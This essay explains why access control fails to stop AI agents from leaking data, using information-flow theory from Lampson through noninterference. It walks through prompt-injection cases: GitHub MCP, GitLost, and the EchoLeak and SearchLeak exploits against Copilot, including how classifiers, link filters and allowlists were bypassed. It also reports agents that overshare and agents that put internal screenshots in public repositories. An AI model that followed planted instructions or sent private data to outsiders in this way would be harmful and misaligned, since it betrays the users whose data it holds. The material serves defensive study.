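# How AI agents leak data through information flows that access control does not cover

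## What access control decides and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and picks the next step until it finishes the task or gives up. Companies and individuals connect agents to mailboxes, document stores and source code because an agent that can't read private data is of limited use. Most agents can also send data out by sending messages, posting comments or fetching web addresses. An agent that can do both can pass private data to an outsider without breaking any access rule, because the rules control who may open a document but not where its contents go afterwards.

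Access control is the set of rules that determine whether a user or program may open, change or call a given resource. Information flow is broader and includes any way the value of one piece of data affects something another party can observe. Pasting a private file into a public web page is an information flow, and so is giving a yes-or-no answer that depends on the file. Computer scientists have known since the early 1970s that controlling access is not enough to control information flow.

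### Subjects, objects and rights

In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) reduced nearly all the access-control schemes of the time to one table, the access matrix. Each row belongs to a party that can act, which later writers call a subject, and each column belongs to an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "write". The system lets a program read a file only if "read" is in the cell for that program and file. Each request names a subject s, an object o and a right r, and the system grants it exactly when r is in the cell A[s, o].

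In Lampson's matrix, a subject can pass on a right only if that right carries a "copy flag". The flag controls whether the subject can pass on the right to read a file, but it has no effect on text the subject has already read. A subject owns any file it creates and may open it to anyone, so a reader who cannot share the original can still retype it into a new file and share that.

An access control table needs something to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, proposed the reference monitor, a trusted component that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device. The study required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every request, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. The study's panel examined a commercial operating system with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was too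 large to meet the third requirement.

Least privilege, the other classic principle, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they also described a more ambitious goal, "putting strings on information", which meant keeping some control over data after its release to an authorised reader. In their example, a tax adviser needs a client's income figures but should not be able to pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Few computer systems had such controls in 1975, and Saltzer and Schroeder judged the mechanisms incomplete.

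### The agent loop

When a user sends an agent a request, the surrounding software assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The context consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something such as open a file or send an email. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Many agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that lets a user connect tools from different suppliers, such as a mail service, a code host and a database.

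Access control applies when an agent calls a tool. A code host, for instance, checks the credentials sent with the call and returns either the file or an error. Once the file's text is in the agent's context, it has no access rules of its own, and the next tool call can include any part of it.

Conventional software has the same gap, but there a reviewer can at least read the code and see which data goes where. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent composes its course of action while it runs, out of text that mixes instructions with outside observations. Two runs of the same request may open different files and call different services. Zhou and Zhang conclude that each boundary needs an authorisation decision of its own, since permission to read a document need not include authority to transmit it. (They use "access control" broadly enough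 to take in rules on information flow; the older and narrower sense stops at the opening of the resource.)

An agent's context mixes text from different sources, which also gives outsiders a way to influence the agent. A language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those in a web page or email it reads, because "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). In indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them.

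### A leak made of permitted steps

GitHub, the largest host of program code, keeps code in repositories that are either private or public. Anyone with an account can open an "issue" on a typical public repository, usually to report a bug, and others reply in comments. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on defences for agents, uses a case with two people. Alex works for a company and can read its private repository. Sofia is an outsider. Alex's agent acts on GitHub with Alex's rights, so the access matrix looks roughly like this:

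| Subject | Private repository | Public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | read, write | read, write, comment |
| Agent acting for Alex | read, write | read, write, comment |
| Sofia | none | read, open issues, comment |

The leak takes five steps, each with its own entry in the table.

1. Sofia opens an issue on the public repository. Its text asks for information from the private repository to appear in a comment. She has the right to open issues.
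2. Alex asks the agent to deal with the open issues, and the agent reads Sofia's. It has the right to read the public repository.
3. The model follows the text of the issue and calls a tool that reads a file in the private repository. Alex may read that file, so the agent may too.
4. The agent posts a comment on the public issue with the private text in it. It has the right to comment.
5. Sofia reads the comment, as anyone may.

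A perfect reference monitor would approve all five requests. At the end Sofia has the private text, although her cell for the private repository is still empty. The same flow is possible in any system where one subject may read object X and write object Y, and another subject may read Y. The contents of X can then reach the second subject, whatever its own rights over X. The comment leaks data because its words came from a private file, but the triple that the monitor checks does not include that fact.

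Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated such a leak with GitHub's official MCP server and Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The user only made a harmless request to see the open issues. The agent copied private details, including the test user's salary and plan to move to South America, into a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public repository. Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

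The same pattern appeared a year later in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a GitHub feature that runs an AI agent when something happens in a repository. Levi's *GitLost* (July 2026) describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body, and it could post a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. It fetched the README files (the front-page descriptions) of one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails against this failed. mcp.directory's page on the flaw, also titled *GitLost*, recorded no code fix as of July 2026. Both cases are researchers' demonstrations on test repositories, so they show that the leak works but not how often attackers have used it.

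A person reviewing the agent's actions could in principle stop step 4. By default, the client program in the 2025 demonstration asks its user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. In its article, Microsoft similarly argues that routine approvals scale poorly and gradually make people less vigilant.

Content scanning catches some leaks. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). A scanner can detect credentials because they have recognisable formats, but it would miss a salary or a relocation plan, which has no such format.

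The matrix arguably gave the agent too much access. An agent that answers strangers' issues has no obvious need to read private repositories, and without that right the GitLost leak could not have happened. Least privilege is good advice here, and Invariant Labs recommended a version of it that lets an agent access only one repository per session. This rule goes beyond the matrix because it compares the current call with earlier ones. It also prevents legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as copying a bug fix from a private code base to its public counterpart.

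For tasks like that the agent needs both rights, so least privilege cannot remove either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. A sandbox controls only whether the agent has access to information in the first place. The paper analyses eleven published attacks on agents, and its summary marks a failure to secure information flow in all eleven and a breach of least privilege in six. The paper selects its own cases, so the ratio cannot be applied to attacks in general, but it suggests that tighter permissions alone would have left several of the leaks open.

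### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The agent in the example follows Sofia's instructions using Alex's access rights. Earlier programs have had the same problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler, a program that translates source code, the right to write to a protected directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

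Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources" and could not specify which one to use for each file. It was supposed to use its own authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output, but the operating system provided no way to make that distinction. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that both name a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

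Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's story to AI agents and recommends the same remedy. The cause of the problem is the same, but the remedy fits agents less well. Hardy's compiler received the file name in its own slot, so a designer could attach the right authority to that slot. A model receives Alex's request and Sofia's issue as one run of text, with no separate slot to tie Sofia's instructions to Sofia's rights. Capabilities would limit what a planted issue can reach, but if Alex's task requires both repositories, the agent will hold valid capabilities for both and could still copy data from a file it may read to a page it may write.

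Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the conditions for this kind of theft the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that combines all three is vulnerable to an attacker who can get it to read their text. The GitHub MCP server supplied all three by itself, because it read strangers' issues, opened private repositories and published pull requests. More often, a user creates the combination by connecting several tools that are each harmless alone, and then no single vendor can prevent it. Willison lists such leaks in more than a dozen products since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the specific route through which the data left.

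### Leaks without an attacker

The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft. Agents also leak data when nobody has attacked them, and two of the three conditions are enough for that: access to private data and a way to send it out.

*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, September 2026) describes a large case. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that a change to a user interface worked, and the obvious proof was a screenshot. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through the browser, but these agents work from the command line, so some of them put the images in public repositories and linked to them. The research group Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Some showed customer billing records or unreleased features.

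At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the agent created a new public repository in the developer's personal account, outside the part of GitHub that the company's security team could see. Across all the organisations, 93 per cent of the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour in a test with the coding agent Claude Code and the model Opus 5. The agent could not attach images from the private repository, so it created a public one to hold them. The developers were allowed to see those screens and to open repositories in their own accounts, so these uploads did not violate the matrix either.

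Smaller disclosures happen during ordinary tasks. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of agents that act on websites, calls this problem "natural agentic oversharing". A user asks an agent to do a task, such as finding affordable glucose test strips, and gives it access to emails, a calendar and chat history. Only some of that material is relevant to the task. The agent overshares when it reveals irrelevant material to an outside party through any action that party can observe.

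Accidental leaks and attacks can therefore follow the same routes. Microsoft's article gives designers the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because the model makes a mistake or an attacker directs it. Defences that only try to recognise malicious text address attacks but not mistakes. A policy on where private data may go, such as the labels that Microsoft proposes against the GitHub leak, applies to both.

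### Lampson's three kinds of channel

A policy of that sort has to cover every way data can leave, and a public comment is only the most obvious one. Lampson (1973) made the first attempt at a complete list in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Even if the program can open only the files the customer has given it, it may pass their contents to its owner. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike wrong results, which would give the customer evidence. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem and sorted the possible leakage paths, or channels, into three groups.

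Storage channels use anything that the program can write and an outsider can read, immediately or later, such as a file in the owner's directory, a temporary file or a message to another program. Less obviously, if the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, an outsider who tries to open it learns one bit, and the program can use three such files to send a steady stream of bits. For agents, storage channels include long-term memory, shared caches and messages between agents.

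Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce but that also carry extra information. Lampson's example was the bill for a service, a copy of which must go to the service's owner. A bill in a strict format can carry only a few bits or tens of bits of smuggled data. An agent's legitimate outputs can carry much more. They include a reply that loads an image from an outside address when the user's screen displays it, a request to a permitted website, and the choice and order of permitted actions. The GitHub comment belongs to two groups, because it is stored text that an outsider reads later and also output that the agent had good reason to produce.

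A covert channel is one that was not designed to carry information. For example, one program can vary its load on the machine while another measures the slowdown. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding gets the message through as long as the load has any effect. The timing and size of an agent's network messages can carry data in the same way.

Lampson's general remedy for legitimate and covert channels was masking, in which the customer, not the program, determines everything that goes into the channel. This works for a bill, which the customer can compute from a published price list, but it suits agents badly because people use them to write text they have not worked out themselves. Lampson's note also offers a less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in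 a 1975 reply that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels reduces performance unreasonably.

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He gave six main examples, which covered the full range he had been able to think of. Later theorists instead defined a leak in a way that does not require a list of channels.

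## How information-flow theory defines a leak

The theory grew out of military computing, where one machine held files of several classifications and served users with different clearances.

### Bell–LaPadula and its blind spots

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) models such a machine as a system that moves from state to state as programs gain and give up access to files. Every subject has a clearance and every object a classification, on a scale such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. The model keeps Lampson's access matrix and adds two rules that a file's owner cannot waive. The first, "no read up", lets a subject read an object only if its clearance is at least as high as the object's classification. The second, "no write down", is called the *-property (star property) in the paper and prevents a subject that is reading at one level from writing at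 a lower one.

The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) explains why the *-property is needed. Without it, a subject could copy secret text into an unclassified file, and the system could no longer control who saw the text. Bell also simplified the check by giving each subject a current level. The subject may read files at or below that level and add only to files at or above it.

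In the GitHub example, the *-property would stop Alex's agent at step 4, because the agent has read from the private repository and is trying to write to the public one. But the rule covers only files that a subject holds open at the same time. After closing a secret file, a subject may lower its current level and write to a less secret file, which is safe only if the subject has retained nothing from the secret file. An agent keeps the text in its context after the file closes, so its level would have to stay high for as long as the context lasts.

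Under the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula's model, a system is secure exactly when it starts in a secure state and every later step preserves the rules. Many people took this theorem as evidence that the rules were the right ones. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean reversed the write rule so that programs could copy secret data into unclassified files, and showed that the same theorem still held. The theorem is not evidence for the rules because it follows from reasoning step by step over states, and would hold for almost any definition of a secure state.

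A demonstration from about 1976 exposed a more practical gap. Tom Van Vleck recounts on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, that he had told a colleague, Bob Mullen, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes running on a busy Multics machine at MIT. When Van Vleck typed into one, the other printed the same text a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The sender signalled by reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each read, since a page already in memory arrives faster. Both processes only read a public file and checked a clock, so neither broke the *-property. The Bell–LaPadula rules cover reading and writing files, but the message was carried by how long the reads took.

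### Labels that combine

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) starts from information flow rather than operations. Each object has a security class, which later writers call a label. In Denning's model, a flow from class A to class B takes place whenever the value of some data in B depends on data in A. The model also needs an ordering of the labels and a way to combine them.

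The ordering, written A → B, means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The combination, written A ⊕ B, is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. If a program computes a value from the objects a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

Denning argued that the structure of the labels follows from consistency. If a program may copy a to b and then b to c, banning a direct copy from a to c achieves nothing, so the ordering of labels must be transitive. If a program may store a + b in c, it may also store a there, since it can set b to zero first. The combined label must therefore be at least as restrictive as the label of each part. It need not be more restrictive than that, because a place that may receive a and b separately can compute their combination anyway. So the combined label, A ⊕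 B, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both A and B. This is called the least upper bound, or join. A finite ordered set in which every pair of elements has a join and a greatest lower bound is a lattice.

On the military scale, the join of two levels is the higher one. In Denning's richer example, labels are sets of categories, such as medical, financial and criminal records. The join of {medical} and {financial} is {medical, financial}, and data with that label may go only to places approved for both. An agent's summary of a payroll file and a doctor's letter would get this label even if it quoted neither. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents the Bell–LaPadula model as one way to enforce Denning's kind of policy.

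Labels make the GitHub leak easy to detect. The agent composed its comment from Sofia's public issue and a private file, so the comment has the label public ⊕ private, which is private. Its destination is public, and private → public does not hold. The ordering is transitive, so a sequence of steps is secure if each step is, and the system can check steps one at a time. For the access matrix, by contrast, Denning cites a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a given process will eventually acquire a right.

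A system must also check labels everywhere data can leave. ADEPT-50, an operating system of the late 1960s, raised a process's label as the process opened more sensitive files. But according to Denning, it still let a process with top-secret clearance write to an existing file of a lower security class, regardless of what the process had read.

### Explicit and implicit flow

The join rule is simple to apply when a program copies or combines data, which is an explicit flow. Data can also get out by deciding what the program does next. In this two-line program, the secret is a single bit:

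```
public := 0
if secret = 1 then public := 1
```

At the end, `public` equals `secret`, even though no line copies the secret. Denning called this an implicit flow. It occurs even when the assignment in the second line does not run, because an observer who finds `public` still at 0 knows that the secret is 0.

An agent can also leak data through its choice of web pages. Suppose it reads a patient's test result and then visits a public health site, where it opens the page on treatment if the result is positive and the page on prevention if it is negative. The request contains no text from the medical record, but a site operator who knows roughly how the agent behaves can infer the result from the server log. If the agent opens a page only for positive results, the absence of a request can also suggest a negative result.

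Implicit flows are hard to catch while a program runs. A tracker can notice that an assignment depends on a secret and label the result accordingly, but it has nothing to label when the assignment doesn't happen. Denning gives a three-line program by J. S. Fenton that exploits this. The secret is `a`, and the other two variables start out false with public labels:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
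if not c then b := true
```

| Secret `a` | After the second line | After the third line |
|---|---|---|
| true | `c` is false, label public | `b` is true, label public |
| false | `c` is true, label secret | `b` is false, label public |

In both cases, `b` ends up equal to the secret but is labeled public. The tracker applies its rule correctly and still releases the secret.

Denning's remedy was to analyse the program before it runs. The compiler finds every variable that the second line could change and inserts an instruction to raise its label whether or not the change takes place. This requires the program's full text. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the alternative for a tracker that has access only to the current run, which is to treat everything after a choice influenced by a secret as secret too. Labels then only rise, and results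 end up with labels too restrictive for their intended use. Sabelfeld and Myers give this problem, called label creep, as a reason why purely run-time labelling was too restrictive for general use. The problem is acute for agents because the model chooses every step based on its whole context, so after it reads one private file, every later action may depend on that file.

Blocked operations can also leak information. Denning describes a program that holds a secret number x and attempts x forbidden operations. The system blocks every one, and the program's owner learns x by counting the entries in the record of aborted operations.

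### Noninterference

Denning's model covers transfers between objects and leaves out covert channels. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference without referring to objects or transfers. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

In the formal version, w is any sequence of commands that users give to the system, and wᵤ is the output that user u sees after it. Deleting from w every command given by group G leaves a shorter sequence, p(w). Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

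wᵤ = p(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In other words, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen had the first group never touched the system.

For programs, later work usually compares two runs with different secrets. Write M =ₗ N if the starting memories M and N agree on all public values, and C(M) for the memory that program C leaves behind. A deterministic program C that always finishes satisfies noninterference if, for all M and N,

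M =ₗ N implies C(M) =ₗ C(N).

If two runs of a program have the same public inputs, they must produce the same public outputs. The two-line program breaks this rule because changing the secret from 0 to 1 changes `public` from 0 to 1.

To apply this to the GitHub leak, we keep Alex's request, Sofia's issue and the public repository the same and change only the salary in the private file. If the agent's comment changes, there is a leak. This is true whether the agent copied the salary, translated it, rounded it or chose a different greeting because of it. The same test covers the agent's choice of web page, so nobody has to list the ways a secret might leak.

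Someone still has to list what outsiders can observe. Goguen and Meseguer count only the outputs in their model, and they do not try to describe other ways users may learn things. They also leave aside what a user can infer from authorised information. More generally, Sabelfeld and Myers say that a system protects confidential data only with respect to a model of what attackers and users can observe. The Multics machine might satisfy noninterference if only the contents of files count as outputs, but it fails if the time taken by a read also counts.

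Randomness complicates the definition further. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs may differ for reasons unrelated to any secret. Some versions of noninterference for such systems require only that the set of possible public outputs be the same for every secret. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows how weak this requirement can be, using a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. The system passes because the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, yet an implementation that always outputs the secret bit is also allowed. For a model that samples its words, a sound definition would have to compare how likely each output is under each secret, since an attacker who can repeat a request can estimate those probabilities.

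### Why a single run cannot settle the question

Suppose Alex's agent reads a private file and then posts the comment "Done" on a public issue. If it would have posted "Done" whatever the file contained, the comment reveals nothing about the file. If it would have posted "Not yet" had the file's contents been different, the comment leaks information about the file. The log of the run is the same in both cases.

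Clarkson and Schneider formalized the difference between access control and noninterference. They represent a run as a trace, which is a sequence of states. Access control is a property of single traces, so a reference monitor can check it request by request. Noninterference is a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which others are possible. They called such conditions hyperproperties. A monitor that observes only one run therefore lacks the information to decide whether the system satisfies noninterference.

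Two runs of a program can be enough to prove a leak. A technique called self-composition uses this fact by joining a program P to a copy P′ with renamed variables. If the public variables of P and P′ match at the start, they must also match at the end, whatever the secrets in each copy. This requirement is an ordinary property of the combined program, so standard methods can verify it. A tester could likewise run an agent twice with different private data and compare what it sends out. A difference that chance does not explain would show a leak, but matching outputs for one pair of secrets would be little evidence that the agent protects others.

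An enforcement method is sound if it never lets a violation through. A monitor cannot check noninterference from one run, so a sound monitor has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check, which blocks some harmless runs. In Clarkson and Schneider's example of such a rule, the system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A monitor can detect every violation of this rule, but it would block both the "Done" that leaks data and the harmless one.

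Checking the program in advance is more precise, because the analysis can consider every path. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), by Denning and Denning, described how to build such a check into a compiler. Once the two branches of a secret-dependent test rejoin, the analysis can treat the next steps as public again, since the program reaches them whatever the secret is. The analysis must still be cautious, so it rejects some safe programs. For example, a standard check rejects a program that sets `public` to 5 if the secret is 1 and to 5 otherwise, although its output never varies.

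An agent has no such program text to check in advance. Web applications pose a milder version of this problem because they may create and execute new code while running. *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages* combines a run-time monitor with static analysis of each new piece of code as it appears. This works because an analyser can inspect the branches in the new code, whereas the reasons for a language model's next tool call are not available in that form.

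### Programs that stop, hang or take longer

The weaker version of the two-run definition, termination-insensitive noninterference, compares only pairs of runs that both finish. It therefore accepts a program that loops forever if the secret is 0 and otherwise sets `public` to 0. Anyone who can tell whether the program has hung learns whether the secret is 0. Researchers long tolerated this leak because they thought a run could reveal at most one bit.

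Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008) that the one-bit estimate fails for programs that produce output as they run. Their example program counts up from zero, prints each number on a public channel, and loops forever when the number equals the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. Leading analysis tools of the time accepted this program because the loop that prints does not depend on the secret, and the branch that does depend on it prints nothing.

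To measure leakage, Askarov and colleagues defined an attacker's knowledge as the set of secrets consistent with the outputs so far. Under termination-sensitive noninterference, that set never shrinks. Their version of the weaker condition lets it shrink only because another output appeared, not because of the output's value. They then proved that an attacker can do essentially no better than counting. A program that satisfies the weaker condition cannot reliably leak a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length, and if all secrets are equally likely, a polynomial number of outputs gives only a negligible advantage in guessing.

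A program can leak a secret by producing one output for each possible value and stalling at the correct one. Revealing a 128-bit encryption key this way would take up to 2¹²⁸ outputs, which protects the key. A salary in whole thousands has little protection, because a few hundred outputs would reveal it. An agent leaks in the same way if it posts a progress note after each item in a list and stalls at the item that matches a private record.

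To enforce the stronger condition, an analyser must either prove that every loop ends, which is difficult, or forbid loops that depend on secrets. Timing-sensitive versions also require public outputs to appear at the same moments whatever the secret is. In Van Vleck's account, closing the channel that runs through demand for the processor would require the scheduler to give the higher security levels fixed time slots and leave the processor idle when those levels did not need it.

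### Useful work that noninterference forbids

Even the weakest of these definitions rules out a great deal of ordinary computing. A login page must respond differently to a right and a wrong password, so its response depends on a secret. A hospital that publishes average waiting times publishes a number computed from private records. An agent that tells a customer when a parcel will arrive has to look in a private order system, and a different entry there would produce a different reply. Noninterference counts all of these as violations, and it does not distinguish them from publishing the whole database. (Researchers who want a matter of degree count the leaked bits instead.)

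Practical systems therefore need declassification, the deliberate, authorised release of restricted data. The Bell–LaPadula model allowed this crudely, by exempting trusted subjects from the *-property. Bell required a demonstration that such a subject would not mix information of different levels in the way the rule was meant to prevent. Goguen and Meseguer thought it "unnecessarily dangerous" to let any subsystem act without limits, and wanted designers to state exactly what each one may do and then verify it.

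Military labels also presuppose a central authority that sets levels and decides on exemptions. A company, its customers and its software suppliers have no such common authority. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for parties that do not trust one another. Each label contains one or more policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers whom that owner permits. Take a document with this label:

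{company: Alex, Bea; bank: Bea, Carl}

Only Bea may read the document, because only she appears in both the company's policy and the bank's. Data derived from several sources carries the policies of all of them, which is the join in this system. An owner may relax its own policy but nobody else's. If the company added Carl to its list, Carl could read the document because the bank already allows it. The company could not give Alex access, because Alex is not on the bank's list.

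This model can handle the tax adviser in Saltzer and Schroeder's example. The tax return depends on the client's income figures and the adviser's confidential methods, so its label contains a policy from each. The adviser can remove their own policy to give the return to the client, but cannot remove the client's policy, so the figures cannot go to the mailing-list firm. This holds even if the client has no reason to trust the adviser's software. Myers and Liskov developed the model further in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, and the compiler for Jif, an extension of Java, checks such labels mostly before a program runs.

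### Labels between processes

Jif checks only programs written in Jif. Three research systems, Asbestos (2005), HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007), moved the checks to the boundaries between running programs. Asbestos and HiStar were new operating systems, while Flume added its checks to ordinary Linux. Each process has a label, and the system compares labels whenever a process sends data to another, writes a file or uses the network. Users and applications can create categories, and whoever creates a category can authorise releases from it, as owners can in Myers and Liskov's model.

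These systems treat anything a process sends out as something that may depend on anything it has taken in. This covers explicit and implicit flows within the process without any analysis of its code, but it is imprecise. For example, a mail program that has read one secret message cannot send a harmless one to an outsider unless a process with the right to declassify approves it. Designers respond by splitting a service into many small processes, each of which handles one user's data.

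A change to a label can itself carry information. Denning warned that if a file's label rises when secret data enters it, a user who can no longer open the file learns that the label changed, and a program can use that event as a signal. Asbestos allowed such signals because it automatically raised a process's label when the process received more sensitive data. HiStar and Flume instead required a process to raise its own label before receiving such data, so the change did not depend on a secret the process had not yet seen.

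## Replies that send data when they are displayed

Access rules let an agent put private text in a reply to its own user, who is already allowed to read everything the agent can read. But when a chat window displays the reply, it also loads any images the reply links to, and the browser requests each image from whatever server the link specifies.

### How an image carries text out

Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses punctuation to mark headings, links and images. An image is written as a caption and a web address. The address begins with the name of a server, and almost any text can follow. A leak through an image address takes four steps.

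1. An outsider's instructions reach the agent's context, for instance in an email, a web page or an entry planted in the agent's memory.
2. The model follows them and writes a reply containing an image. The image's address names the outsider's server and includes a private detail from the context.
3. The chat window turns the notation into a picture, and the user's browser requests the address at once.
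4. The outsider's server writes the requested address to its log, as web servers normally do. It can return a blank picture or nothing at all.

The agent calls no tool in steps 2 to 4, so a monitor that checks tool calls has nothing to check. The request comes from the user's browser, which routinely loads images from other sites. A single web address can commonly hold a couple of thousand characters, or about a page of text, far more than Lampson's bill could carry.

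A reply that includes an image from an outside server has two recipients, the user and whoever runs that server. The flow is secure only if both are allowed to have the data. Labels on data would not help if the system treated the reply as a message to the user alone.

A clickable link can carry the same text in its address, but unless the app previews links, nothing is sent until the user clicks. The link's visible words can be harmless, so the user may never look at the address behind them. Many messaging apps preview a link by fetching the page when a message arrives, so they can show its title and a picture. If an agent posts its reply in such an app, the fetch sends the address, and the text in it, to the outsider's server without a click.

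### The list of permitted hosts

The usual defence is a content security policy, which a website sends to the browser along with a page. The policy can list the servers from which the page may load images, and the browser refuses to contact any other server for an image. This stops the leak described above even when the model has followed the planted instructions, because the outsider's server is not on the list.

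The policy fails when a permitted host will fetch other addresses on request. An image search engine, for example, may offer to look up a picture by its address. The model can then write an image address that points to the search engine and contains a second address, which points to the outsider's server and includes the private text. The browser sends the request because the search engine is on the list. The search engine then fetches the second address from its own data centre, where the browser's policy does not apply. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery.

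Putting a host on the list amounts to deciding that private data may go there. That decision is wrong for any host that forwards requests to arbitrary addresses, even if the host belongs to the same company as the chat window. (The list also does nothing about an outsider who learns a fact from which of several fixed images the browser loads, if the outsider can see requests to a permitted host.)

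### EchoLeak

Researchers have broken these defences three times in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails, files, internal sites and chats. Only people inside an organisation can use its Copilot, but anyone can email them.

The security company Aim Security found the first of these flaws, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The attack used an email, but it was "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. It worked the next time the victim asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. To make that more likely, Aim Security wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as staff onboarding and leave.

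*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' own account of the checks the email had to get past. Microsoft ran a classifier on incoming text to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.

Another filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's replies. It recognised the common Markdown notation for them but missed a less common one that puts the address on a separate line. The first version of the attack used this notation for a clickable link. The researchers then switched to an image, which the browser would request without a click.

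At this point the content security policy blocked them. It allowed nearly thirty host patterns, most for Microsoft services, and the researchers searched these services for one that would fetch an outside address. SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, had an embedding function that could do this. The policy allowed every SharePoint site, including one the outsider had set up, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to it. An address belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, could also fetch an outside address and required no invitation.

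The user might still have noticed the strange email among the sources Copilot cited. The attacker therefore wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, and Copilot left it out of its citations.

None of these checks established where the words in the image's address came from. Ravia calls the fault an "LLM Scope Violation", in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. This fault is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Aim developed its own guardrails against such violations, so it had some interest in presenting them as a new class of threat. Willison, commenting on Ravia's article, called EchoLeak an extended variant of known attacks.

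Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before Aim published the details on 11 June 2025. Ravia writes that, to the best of the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

### SearchLeak

The second flaw, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), required one click. The security company Varonis found it in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, meetings and files (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). The search page's web address can include a query, and Copilot treated the text of that query as instructions. An outsider could therefore put instructions in a link and send it to the victim by any route. The link led to Microsoft's domain, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to block it.

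In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into an image address. A subject line alone can be valuable because some services put one-time login codes in it. The attack could reach anything the victim could open, including calendar entries and indexed files.

Microsoft's check on Copilot's output wrapped each reply in a code block, which makes the browser show any image instruction as plain text. But the check ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. An inspection of the finished reply would have found only plain text.

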